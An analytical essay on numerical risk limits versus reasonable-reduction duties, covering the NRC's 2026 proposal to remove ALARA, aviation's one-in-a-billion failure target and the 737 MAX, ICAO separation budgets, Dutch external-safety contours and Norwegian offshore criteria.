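Doses at American reactors fell more slowly after keeping them ALARA became a legal duty, which suggests that the duty was not the main cause of the decline. The rules said only that licensees should keep doses ALARA until a 1991 revision made this a requirement, which licensees had to meet by 1994. Collective dose per reactor fell by 74% in the 14 years before 1994 and by another 74% in the 30 years after. However, doses were unusually high in 1980, and many companies had run ALARA programmes long before they had to.

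The size of the limit seems to matter even less. American pressurised-water reactors had an average collective dose of 320 person-mSv in 2024, compared with 500 for such reactors abroad, even though the American worker limit is two and a half times ICRP's. The average for American boiling-water reactors was nearly five times the foreign one, but many of the foreign reactors are Japanese plants that stopped generating after Fukushima.

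Regulators also reward low doses, however the duty is worded. The NRC ranks reactors by their average collective dose over three years and uses the ranking to help decide how many inspection hours each site receives. Some plants must always rank last, so operators have a reason to reduce doses even when their workers are already far below the limit. This incentive may well have reduced doses more than the requirement to do what is "reasonable", which inspectors can seldom enforce precisely.

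Still, in its proposal to abolish the duty, the NRC writes that workers rarely approach even small fractions of the limits because of dose management "generally founded on ALARA practices". This statement is more credible because it weakens the agency's own case for removing the duty. Most likely, ALARA gave companies a reason to measure doses, employ specialists and plan jobs around exposure, while savings from shorter outages covered much of the cost.

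### The proposal to remove ALARA

The proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, appeared in the Federal Register on 15 July 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) writes that it would be the most significant revision of the NRC's radiation standards since 1991. The rule responds to Executive Order 14300, which told the agency to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model. According to the American Institute of Physics' policy bulletin (AIP), the order criticised the model as lacking a "sound scientific basis". The NRC still kept the model because it found no alternative with enough scientific support.

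The agency's main complaint is that "reasonable" has no clear meaning. Companies differ widely in what they will spend to avoid a given dose, and NRC reports that they generally spend well above its own figure of $520 per person-mSv. It argues that companies are now expected to use any available means of reducing dose, whatever the benefit, and that inspectors can enforce so vague a duty selectively. This spending could also discourage nuclear power and so do more harm than the radiation.

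Some people do misunderstand ALARA. The summary of a radio report by Brumfiel (2026), *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, describes it as a standard designed to keep exposure "as low as possible", but ALARA has never been such a standard. In 2021, when the NRC rejected three petitions to drop ALARA and the no-threshold model, it explained that a company complies by taking reasonable measures, even if its doses are not the lowest achievable. The agency now says that this description is still correct but that another clarification would not change behaviour.

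The NRC's estimate of the savings is hard to reconcile with its account of heavy costs. It expects the rule to save industry $9.53m a year. If all of that went to the 93 reactors, each would save about $100,000 a year, roughly what it earns in two and a half hours. The benefit to new reactors may be larger, and the agency says it could not quantify everything. McDermott (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects little change at existing plants but thinks clearer requirements would help developers of small reactors move faster.

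The summary of the draft regulatory analysis lists these savings, along with about $0.9m a year for regulators, and concludes that exposure would stay "within safe limits", but it gives no figure for any extra dose. At $520 per person-mSv, the harm would outweigh the total saving of about $10.5m if collective dose rose by more than 20,000 person-mSv a year. An increase of that size is about 30% of the 2024 total for licensees in the NRC's exposure report, and the model predicts that each year of it would cause roughly one additional death. The percentage would be smaller if the total included workers at sites that state governments regulate on the NRC's behalf.

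### What would replace the duty

Licensees would follow a "graded approach to dose management" instead of ALARA, and would have to do more as doses rise towards the limit. The NRC's examples are steps that its rules already require. Employers must train workers above 1 mSv a year and monitor the doses of those above 5 mSv. The stated purpose is to ensure that nobody exceeds the limit.

Cutting a worker's dose from 20 mSv to 10 mSv would do little to keep it under the 50 mSv limit, because both doses are already far below that. The NRC plans to issue guidance under which a company may refuse a measure that costs more than $520 for each person-mSv it averts. This implies that the company should adopt cheaper measures, as it would under a well-run ALARA programme. But the NRC will not publish the guidance until the rule is final, and it describes the method as one acceptable approach. Whether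 the limit remains a ceiling or becomes an allowance depends largely on whether inspectors can act against a company that ignores a cheap measure.

The NRC's proposal would let a company comply without analysing any projected public dose below 0.25 mSv a year, making a quarter of the public limit an allowance. In Britain, ONR's current objective for public exposure is 0.02 mSv a year. The NRC would also raise the constraint on radioactive releases from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year. Someone exposed at that level for 70 years would have a risk of fatal cancer of nearly 9 in 10,000, up from 3.5 in 10,000 at the present constraint. Few people would receive close to that dose from today's sites. When the Environmental Protection Agency studied 412 facilities, most exposed nobody to more than 0.01 mSv and none exceeded 0.1 mSv.

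The new "planned occupational dose limit extension" comes closest to a pure allowance. An employer could subtract a worker's total dose over the current year and the previous four from 250 mSv, and use what remained to exceed the annual limit, up to 100 mSv in a year. Someone who had received 2 mSv in each of the last four years would have 242 mSv left. NRC writes that "there often exists unused retrospective dose that could be safely used". Under its own model, however, a dose of 100 mSv carries a 1 in 200 risk of fatal cancer, and the worker's earlier low doses do not reduce that risk.

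Employers would have to approve each extension in writing and tell the worker about the risks, and they could not use one for minors or for workers who have declared a pregnancy. Demand may be small, since no licensee has reported using a similar provision that has allowed special exposures of up to twice the annual limit since 1991. The NRC blames the paperwork, which the new process would reduce.

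### Objections and the state of the rule

The strongest objection to the proposal comes from its own account of the science. The agency considered switching to pass-or-fail limits but decided that the evidence did not support them, because nobody has established a dose below which radiation causes no cancer. It cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that any such threshold is no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of the worker limit. Uncertainty about very low doses is therefore a fair reason to stop trying to cut doses by hundredths of a millisievert near a plant's fence, but not to relax the duty for a radiographer receiving 30 mSv.

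McDermott asked whether doses would creep towards the limits without ALARA. The NRC answered that the limits are well below levels associated with health effects, and pointed to its remaining standards and to industry practice. Companies could keep their existing programmes, which would comply with the new rule. But the National Law Review (2026) suggests that licensees consider whether dropping ALARA from their programmes would bring "operational or economic benefits". A company that takes this advice will look first at measures that go beyond the requirements.

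Nieh said in a press release that the NRC is "raising the standard for regulatory clarity, not lowering the standard for safety", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). At a public meeting, NRC staff stressed that 0.25 mSv is the reporting threshold for releases, and that companies would still have to monitor and record smaller amounts. The American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT, 2026), whose field includes industrial radiography, also reports that several participants thought the comment period was too short for changes on this scale. The NRC refused to extend it.

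Comments closed on 31 August. In July the agency expected to finish the rule "in the coming months", and the executive order set a deadline of 23 November for final rules. ALARA remains binding on NRC licensees until a final rule takes effect.

The Department of Energy, which runs its own nuclear sites and has already stopped using ALARA, may provide the first direct evidence of the duty's effect on doses. It publishes its workers' doses separately from those at NRC-licensed sites. If doses at the department's sites rise over the next few years while those at NRC-licensed sites under ALARA do not, and the amount and type of work at the department's sites stay about the same, the duty was probably holding doses down. The comparison will become harder once the NRC drops ALARA too. Researchers would then have to look for a change within the NRC's records, especially among radiographers, whose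 doses could rise the most before the cost of longer outages or a poor inspection ranking discouraged further increases.

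## Aviation's one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic failures

Any airliner system failure that would probably destroy the aircraft should have a chance of no more than about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per hour of flight, one of the smallest probabilities in safety regulation. A manufacturer whose calculation comes out below that figure need not go lower, so on paper the target is an allowance. Yet airlines have far fewer accidents than it would permit, probably in large part because certification also includes rules that manufacturers must meet however low the calculated probability is.

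### Where the figure comes from

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) advises manufacturers on how to meet the agency's rule on system failures. An appendix traces the one-in-a-billion target to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They attributed roughly a tenth to faults in aircraft systems, such as flight controls and hydraulics, and reasoned that Concorde should do no worse. The combined probability of all its catastrophic system failures could therefore be at most 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

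Checking that total would have meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft and adding up the results, which the regulators found impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The older European guidance, *AMJ25.1309*, describes the assumption of about 100 conditions as arbitrary. The number of conditions matters because manufacturers compare each one with its own limit. An aircraft with 300 conditions, each just under 10⁻⁹, would have a total of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, three times the original budget. The FAA also accepts a calculated result up to three times the target as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, because data on component failures are imprecise.

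The regulators derived the figures by taking the accident rate of the day as their baseline and dividing it up. The derivation does not account for what a safer design would cost. The FAA adopted the figures in 1982 and has kept them, although it now says they are not accident-rate goals or expectations.

### Pairing severity with probability

One in a billion is the strictest in a series of limits, in which the permitted probability of a failure condition falls as the expected harm increases. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, whatever combination of faults causes it. Manufacturers classify each condition by the worst harm they expect from it.

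| Class | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins or much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to be relied on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

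Each class also has a definition in words. A catastrophic condition must be "extremely improbable", which means nobody expects it to happen during the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates that if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a failure with a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a 10% chance of happening at least once.

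Littlewood and Strigini's figure implies about 100 million flight hours for the fleet. At the limit of one per billion flight hours, the expected number of catastrophic accidents from a single failure condition is about 0.1, which is reasonably close to "not expected". With 100 conditions at the limit, the expected number for the same fleet is about ten, even though each condition is unlikely to cause an accident.

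### Rules that a low probability cannot satisfy

The FAA's rule also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophic failure condition. Suppose one bolt holds a control linkage together, and good data show that such bolts break once in 100 billion hours. The bolt is 100 times better than the target requires, but the design still does not comply, because the designer must assume that the bolt will break and show that the aircraft can still land.

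The FAA requires designs in which no single failure can cause a catastrophe. It allows an exception only where any experienced person would conclude that the failure would not happen, and manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue for one. British regulators took the same view when certifying Concorde. They initially set no numerical target for individual catastrophic conditions, because no single failure was supposed to cause one.

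Designers usually guard against a single failure by adding a backup. Suppose a hydraulic channel fails once in 10,000 hours. On a one-hour flight, two independent channels both fail with probability 10⁻⁸, which is ten times the target. Three all fail with probability 10⁻¹², which is a thousandth of the target. Channels come in whole numbers, so the designer has to install three, and most of the permitted risk goes unused. The warehouse robot was protected in the same way when no route came close to its risk budget.

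The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If one in 1,000 of a channel's failures also disables the other two, perhaps because contaminated fluid reached all three, the combined rate is 10⁻⁷, which is 100 times the target. The FAA therefore counts multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Manufacturers have to look for shared causes, such as a fire, a common power supply or a mistake that mechanics repeat on every channel.

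Design errors need different treatment because a mistake in a computer program is present in every copy from the first flight and appears whenever the inputs that trigger it occur. Three computers running the same faulty program will all make the same error. For complex systems, the FAA regards exhaustive testing as impossible or impractical and accepts "development assurance", a disciplined process of setting requirements, checking them and verifying that the design meets them. The process is stricter when an error could do more harm, but nobody has to calculate the probability that an error remains.

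### Hidden failures and the duty to remove them

The American rule that most resembles ALARP concerns latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen. If a standby pump fails unnoticed, the aircraft flies normally until the main pump fails too. The FAA explains in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the final rule that revised these requirements, that its earlier regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft on which a latent failure and one more failure could together cause a catastrophe.

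Under the revised rule, section 25.1309(b)(4), each significant latent failure "must be eliminated as far as practical". If elimination is not practical, the manufacturer must minimise how long the failure can stay hidden. A latent failure is significant if it could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition.

Suppose the standby pump and the main pump each fail once in a million hours, and mechanics check the standby every 1,000 hours. Just before a check, the chance that the standby has already failed is about 1 in 1,000. Multiplying this chance by the main pump's failure rate gives 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the target. The manufacturer must still fit a sensor that warns the crew if the standby pump fails, unless that is impractical.

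Section 25.1309(b)(5) adds three tests for catastrophes that need only two failures, where either could stay hidden for more than one flight.

- The manufacturer must show that further fault tolerance, such as another backup or a monitor, is impractical.
- Once the hidden failure has happened, the average probability of the catastrophe must be "remote", or about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour at most.
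- The combined probability of the hidden failures must not exceed 1 in 1,000.

A design exactly at both numerical limits would have a catastrophe rate of 10⁻⁸, ten times the general target. That target still applies, so the manufacturer has to do better than at least one of the limits. The limits prevent a design from relying almost entirely on one very reliable part when its backup may have failed months earlier.

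As under ALARP, meeting the numerical target is not enough. Under (b)(5), the manufacturer must also prove that more protection is impractical. The FAA expects manufacturers to use current technology and says that failure monitoring should be "economically practicable", so cost is a factor. But the guidance does not require the cost to be grossly disproportionate to the risk removed before a manufacturer can refuse more protection, and it puts no money value on that risk.

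The duty in (b)(4) does not apply if the system would meet the catastrophic and hazardous targets even with the hidden failure already present. The avionics maker Garmin asked for this exception, which resembles the British practice of not pressing for reductions in the lowest band of risk. The exception is stricter in one way, because the manufacturer must treat the hidden failure as certain.

The FAA's 2022 proposal would have written the 1-in-1,000 limit into (b)(4) for all significant latent failures that could not practically be eliminated. After manufacturers and foreign regulators objected, the FAA moved the number into guidance as one acceptable way to show that exposure is minimal. Many manufacturers will probably stop reducing exposure once they meet it. The revised rule applies when a company seeks certification, so it does not require an airline to add a sensor to an older aircraft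 just because sensors have become cheaper.

### Why testing cannot confirm the target

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail on average once every 10 billion hours, so a single unit would have to run for about 1.14 million years before its first expected failure. With 10,000 units running at once, the test would take 114 years. The FAA's figure is per hour, which makes it ten times less strict, but 10,000 units would still need more than 11 years to produce one expected failure, and a single failure gives little information about the true rate.

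Fixing bugs as they appear does not shorten the test enough, because the bugs that cause frequent failures appear early and those that remain cause failures more and more rarely. In one experimental program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure for each input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed the first few bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

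Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from failure-free testing. If observers know nothing about a program beforehand and see it run for T hours without failing, the probability that it survives another t hours is

T / (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 99% chance of running another ten hours without failure and a 50% chance of running another 1,000. Its chance of running another billion is about one in a million. It would need to run for a billion hours without failure before it had a 50% chance of running a billion more.

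Other evidence gives only limited assurance. If a company's methods have produced 20 successful systems in 20 attempts, the same style of reasoning gives a 95% chance that the next will succeed, which leaves a 5% chance that it will not meet its target. Littlewood and Strigini also warned that a mathematical proof covers a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

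Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 review of their own argument, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt then shifts to whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is right. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station needed a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁷ each time it had to act, while the limit for a newer British reactor design was 10⁻⁹.

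They also objected to how aviation regulators handle software. As they describe it, regulators demand a tiny failure probability, accept that nobody can demonstrate it, and then certify the software on weaker evidence. They argued that if the evidence supports only a higher failure probability, regulators should either refuse the system or openly accept that probability at first. The decision would then rest on a political judgment about acceptable risk instead of a technical claim that nobody can support.

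Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in some cases but not all, so standards are unlikely to require such measurement. For ALARP, this means that a developer who only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk. In aviation, the strictness of the development process depends on how bad a failure would be, so a team that has completed the required steps has no numerical reason to do more.

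### Do accidents fill the budget?

If every airliner had 100 catastrophic conditions exactly at the limit, system failures would cause one catastrophic accident every 10 million flight hours. Commercial jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). At that rate, there would have been almost eight such accidents that year.

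Boeing counts 31 fatal accidents from all causes in the ten years from 2016 to 2025. Airlines flew much less during the pandemic, so they probably flew around 600 million hours over the decade. For that many hours, the budget would permit about 60 accidents from system failures alone.

Most fatal accidents are not caused by the failures this target covers. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) and Boeing's summary both include three fatal accidents in 2025. A regional jet collided with an army helicopter near Washington, a cargo aircraft left the runway in Hong Kong and hit a vehicle, and an MD-11 freighter lost an engine from its wing during take-off. Only the MD-11 accident began with part of the aircraft breaking, and structural rules, rather than the one-in-a-billion target, probably covered that part.

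Both companies leave out Air India Flight 171, which crashed in June 2025 after losing engine thrust and killed 260 people. Investigators had not settled the cause when the companies published their figures. Even if a system failure caused the crash, the total would still be far below the budget.

The industry association IATA (2026) covers a wider group of aircraft, including turboprops, and reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025. Boeing's figures imply that an average jet flight lasts about 2.4 hours, so IATA's rate is roughly one fatal accident per 13 million flight hours. Fatal accidents from all causes are now rarer than the Concorde regulators allowed for system failures alone.

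The ban on single failures is a likely reason for the low accident count, because it forces designers to add backups that often take the calculated risk well below the target. Airlines and manufacturers also lose money and customers after a crash. When a dangerous defect is found in service, the FAA can order operators to fix it, even if the original calculation met the target. The low count doesn't show that manufacturers estimate each probability correctly, since some failure conditions may have probabilities far above 10⁻⁹ while others will never happen.

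The target has also become less demanding relative to the industry's record. Repeating the Concorde derivation with one accident per 13 million hours would give each condition a target of about 8 × 10⁻¹¹, or one in 13 billion. The FAA has kept the original figure because it considers the safety achieved in service acceptable. Keeping it fixed avoids the ratchet that lowered Britain's nuclear dose objectives in 2006, but the figure then has little influence on designs that already do much better.

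### The Boeing 737 MAX

The overall budget was far from used up when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The problem began with how Boeing had classified one failure.

The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when the nose seemed too high. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both accidents a wrong reading made the software push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

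Boeing had classified unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". A major condition may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. The ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, so MCAS could rely on a single sensor. Indonesia's accident investigators also found that, because of the classification, Boeing did not have to do the detailed fault analysis required for hazardous and catastrophic conditions.

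The classification depended on how pilots would react. Boeing assumed that they would quickly notice the movement, counter it with the trim switches on the control column and, if it continued, cut off power to the stabiliser motor. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser without reproducing the sensor fault that caused the movement. The test pilots therefore did not face the fault's other effects, such as a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. During development Boeing had increased the largest single movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees but kept the classification.

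The crash rate depends heavily on how often pilots recover. If a faulty sensor triggered MCAS once in 100,000 hours, the most that the "major" class allows, crews could fail to recover only once in 10,000 activations to keep crashes at one in a billion hours. Before regulators grounded the aircraft, a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS on three known airline flights, and only one crew recovered. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they make a failure rate of one in 10,000 very hard to believe.

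After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's life if nobody corrected the fault. That estimate was far from "not expected during the life of the fleet". The FAA warned pilots but allowed the aircraft to keep flying while Boeing worked on a software change, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

Boeing's redesign compares two sensors, lets MCAS act only once each time the nose rises too high, and limits it so that pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The FAA also changed its guidance following a 2020 law, and now emphasises that manufacturers should document failure modes and how long pilots take to respond. Manufacturers may count a crew's likely response when classifying a failure, but not to replace proper system design, and they should also consider what happens if the crew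 acts late or not at all.

The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error. If specialists judge that pilots would recognise a failure and could respond without excessive workload, a manufacturer may treat the correct response as certain. This is a weakness in the method, because a one-in-a-billion result can then depend on a pilot response whose chance of failure nobody has estimated.

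### A budget for keeping aircraft apart

Air traffic planners use a numerical target more directly as a budget. When they decide how far apart aircraft must be, they calculate the collision risk and compare it with a "target level of safety". The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, generally uses a target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour for each direction in which aircraft can lose separation (vertical, sideways or along the route).

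The best-known case is the halving of vertical separation at cruising altitude from 2,000 to 1,000 feet. Airlines began using the smaller gap over the North Atlantic in 1997, in Europe in 2002 and in the United States in 2005. The change added six cruising levels between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, which let more aircraft fly at heights where they burn less fuel.

Planners assigned half the vertical budget, 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, to errors in the equipment that measures and holds height. The rest covers mistakes such as a pilot mishearing an instruction. In simplified form, the equipment calculation multiplies three quantities:

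passings per hour × chance of sideways overlap × chance of vertical overlap

ICAO's specification assumes that an aircraft passes 2.5 oncoming aircraft each hour at the neighbouring level. The chance that two such aircraft overlap sideways as they pass is about 0.058. The chance that height errors put two aircraft meant to be 1,000 feet apart at the same level is at most 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. Multiplying these three figures gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is the whole equipment budget.

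If traffic doubles the number of passings, height-keeping has to become twice as accurate to stay within the target. Better navigation can also increase the risk, because satellite navigation keeps aircraft much closer to the centre of their route and two aircraft on the same route are then more likely to be directly above one another. If the chance of sideways overlap rises fivefold, the calculated risk rises to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ even if height errors stay the same. On many ocean routes, pilots now fly slightly to the right of the centre line to restore some of the lost protection.

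Regional agencies monitor aircraft heights and recalculate the risk. Some have reported estimates above the target, mainly because aircraft were at the wrong level after misunderstandings between pilots and controllers or between neighbouring control centres. Such results lead to corrective action, while estimates well below the target support a case for reducing the separation between aircraft.

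An ALARP duty would require planners to justify giving up the extra 1,000 feet even after meeting the target. They might well succeed, since the smaller gap saves fuel and creates capacity on every flight. The calculation also leaves out the collision-avoidance equipment on airliners, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, so the actual risk is probably lower than calculated.

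## Where a fixed limit stood alone: Dutch land use and Norwegian oil

Dutch planners decide how close houses may stand to a chemical plant by calculating a risk and comparing it with a numerical limit, much as air traffic planners do when deciding how close aircraft may fly. Norwegian offshore operators also compare their risks with numerical limits, which they set themselves. Both countries recognise a duty to reduce risk below the limit where that is reasonable, but in practice decisions have depended mostly on the limit.

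### One in a million on the map

Dutch "external safety" policy protects people who live, work or spend time near hazardous sites. In *How safe is safe enough?*, a doctoral thesis at Delft, Jongejan (2008) defines individual risk as the yearly probability that an accident at the site would kill someone who stood unprotected at one spot all year. Analysts calculate this probability for points around the site and join those where it equals one in a million to form the contour that planners put on the map.

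The External Safety Decree of 2004 made one in a million a legal limit. Authorities had to refuse permission for a housing estate, school or hospital inside the contour, and for a change at the plant that would extend the contour over such buildings.

The number has a weak basis. According to research that Jongejan cites, it goes back to a cancer study that required a value for negligible risk and proposed one in ten million. The US Environmental Protection Agency later chose one in a million, which is also the lower boundary of the British tolerable band.

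An individual limit takes no account of how many people live just outside the line. The Dutch government therefore added a criterion for large accidents. The yearly chance of an accident that kills n or more people should be no higher than

0.001 / n²

which allows ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years, and 100 or more once in 10 million years. This criterion was never binding. Officials devised it for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) and then applied it to refineries and other large sites. A former senior official's explanation was that politicians thought a looser figure for the other sites would be politically impossible.

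### Building up to the line

In the example of the four designs, the firm uses up the permitted risk, but around a Dutch plant the municipality can do so instead. When the plant becomes safer, its risk contour shrinks, and the municipality can allow housing on land that was off limits.

Jongejan writes that local authorities "build up to the norms" and that plant owners are reluctant to reduce risk below the legal limit. An owner who pays for extra safety gains little, because new neighbours move in closer and soon complain about noise and smoke. Municipalities do not want to widen the safety zone either, because they would lose building land.

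In 2005 the LPG industry agreed with the government to put a heat-resistant coating on its tanker lorries, to make a fire less likely to burst the tanks. This moved the risk contours around filling stations inwards. Jongejan expected some municipalities to get a "free lunch" at the industry's expense, as extra safety or building land. Trains carry dangerous goods from the port of Rotterdam through Dordrecht, and the city similarly asked the transporters to invest in safety so that it could build houses closer to the track.

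New building can more than cancel a safety improvement, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a plant's contour has a radius of 300 metres, and 2,000 people outside it face an average risk of 0.3 in a million a year, or 0.0006 expected deaths. A new safety system cuts everybody's risk by two-thirds and pulls the contour in to 200 metres, so expected deaths fall to 0.0002 a year. The municipality then builds on the 16 hectares between the old line and the new one, and 1,000 people move in at an average risk of 0.6 in a million. They add 0.0006 expected deaths a year, which brings the total to 0.0008, a third higher than before the safety system was installed.

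The houses may well be worth building. If each death is valued at £2m, the risk to the new residents comes to £1,200 a year, or £1.20 each, which is trivial beside the value of building land in a crowded country. Using the whole of a one-in-a-million allowance therefore does little harm on average. The more serious problem is that a single explosion could now kill many more people, which the individual limit does not prevent.

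The evidence that this happens is thin. Jongejan's sources for the owners' reluctance are one representative of the process industry and a 2003 report by two government advisory councils, and he did not count houses. Since Dutch authorities collect safety distances for individual sites, researchers could compare the number of homes just outside each contour before and after it moved.

Dutch dikes must also meet numerical legal minimums, but the authorities often build them higher than required because working on the same dike again later is expensive. Sinking land and rising seas then use up the margin over the following decades. A plant owner has no similar reason to do better than the limit.

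### Ale's comparison with Britain

*Tolerable or Acceptable* (Ale, 2005) compares how Britain and the Netherlands regulated major industrial hazards. Ben Ale, who worked on the Dutch policy from its early years, argues that the meaning of risk criteria depends on their historical, legal and political context, so the same number may mean different things in two countries. He nevertheless found that land use and levels of risk had turned out "very similar", which he called surprising.

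The Dutch and British legal traditions differ. The Dutch system grew out of permits. A ship full of gunpowder blew up in Leiden in 1807 and killed more than 150 people, and rules on licensing and siting dangerous establishments followed. *Third-Party Risk Policies in the Netherlands* (Ale, 2023) traces the policy to a decree on nuisance-causing establishments that Napoleon issued in 1810. In a permit system, an official checks an application against the rules, and an applicant who satisfies them can expect approval. British law starts from a general duty, which still applies after a firm has met a numerical limit. Meeting the one-in-a-million limit is therefore enough for a Dutch housing permit, but it does not discharge a British firm's duty.

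The Dutch and British systems probably reached similar results because a very low limit forces much of the risk reduction that a duty would. The Dutch start at one in a million, while British firms start from a much higher ceiling and have to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If so, the similar results are not evidence of what a loose limit would achieve without a duty behind it. The comparison also covers only two countries, both of which were then subject to the same European directive on major accidents.

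A low fixed limit also costs money. If the 100 people in the four-design example lived on a Dutch housing estate, the firm would have to build design D. Going from C to D costs £20m for each death averted, and under the British test the firm could refuse to do it.

### The limit under the current Act

The Environment and Planning Act replaced the 2004 rules on 1 January 2024. Its quality decree (*Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving*) keeps the limit of one in a million a year for "vulnerable" and "very vulnerable" buildings. For vulnerable buildings, a municipality may accept up to 1 in 100,000 a year for no more than three years. Three years at that level carry the same total risk as 30 years at the normal limit.

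For less vulnerable buildings, one in a million is only a "standard value". The infrastructure ministry's draft amendment, *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid* (2026), explains that authorities must observe a limit value but may depart from a standard value if they give reasons. The ministry calls one in a million the socially acceptable chance of death, so it uses the figure to define acceptable risk.

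The biggest change is outside the contour. The decree defines "attention areas" by how far an accident's effects would reach, however unlikely the accident is. A fire area extends to where the heat falls to 10 kilowatts per square metre, and most explosion areas extend to where the blast pressure falls to 10 kilopascals. A toxic cloud area stops at 1.5 kilometres. Inside these areas, the municipality must take into account the chance that an accident kills ten or more people. Stricter construction rules apply by default in the fire and explosion areas, but the municipality may waive them unless its plan allows a very vulnerable building there.

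In the invented example, the 1,000 new residents between 200 and 300 metres would probably be living inside an attention area. The municipality could still build the houses, but it would have to consider what an explosion would do to them. Meeting the limit is therefore no longer enough, but the obligation is weaker than ALARP because the municipality need not show that reducing the risk further would cost too much.

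### Norwegian operators and their own criteria

By 2005, oil companies on the Norwegian continental shelf had been using "risk acceptance criteria" as upper limits for more than 20 years. Aven and Vinnem's *On the use of risk acceptance criteria* (2005) describes a common industry belief that a meaningful risk analysis was impossible without these criteria. ALARP applied in Norway too, but the criteria played a more active role there than in Britain.

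When a risk limit is fixed in advance, the analysis easily becomes a pass-or-fail test. If the analysts' job is to show that a platform meets the criterion, they can stop once the first layout passes, without drawing a safer one that puts the living quarters further from the gas equipment.

Aven and Vinnem propose a regime without acceptance criteria, in which cost-effectiveness, understood broadly, guides decisions. They regard this as closer to British ALARP practice, though not a copy of it. Their view carries weight because they know the industry well, but it is expert judgment. Measuring the effect of acceptance criteria would require comparing platforms designed with and without them, and companies rarely build the same platform both ways.

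In 2012, Norwegian rules still required each operator to set its own numerical criteria for major accidents and environmental harm. Abrahamsen and Aven (2012), in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, connect this with the principle of internal control, under which the operator is fully responsible for identifying and controlling its hazards. They analyse the practice with expected utility theory, in which a decision-maker weights the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. They conclude that if there are to be criteria, the authorities should set them, because criteria set by the industry would not generally serve society as a whole.

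A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an accident would cost the operator $2bn and everybody else $6bn, and achieving a yearly accident probability p costs 80/p dollars a year. Someone who counts a loss of L minimises

80/p + p × L

and the best choice is p = √(80/L).

| Who chooses | Loss counted | Chosen probability | Yearly safety cost | Operator's expected loss | Others' expected loss |
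|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | $2bn | 2 in 10,000 | $0.4m | $0.4m | $1.2m |
| Authority | $8bn | 1 in 10,000 | $0.8m | $0.2m | $0.6m |

Choosing the looser figure saves the operator $0.2m a year but raises everyone else's expected loss by $0.6m. The operator's written criterion has no effect, because the operator would have picked 2 in 10,000 without it.

This result assumes that the operator counts only its own losses. If the courts made it pay the full $8bn, it would choose the same figure as the authority. An operator that fears for its reputation or its next licence will also choose a lower figure than the table suggests. The result also assumes that the authority knows what safety costs, but the operator knows that better.

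Having the authority set the limit also leaves a pass mark in place. On a platform where safety costs a quarter as much, the best risk level for society is 5 in 100,000, but an operator under the authority's limit of 1 in 10,000 would reduce risk only to that limit. A continuing duty to reduce risk is meant to close this gap.

### The case for a fixed limit

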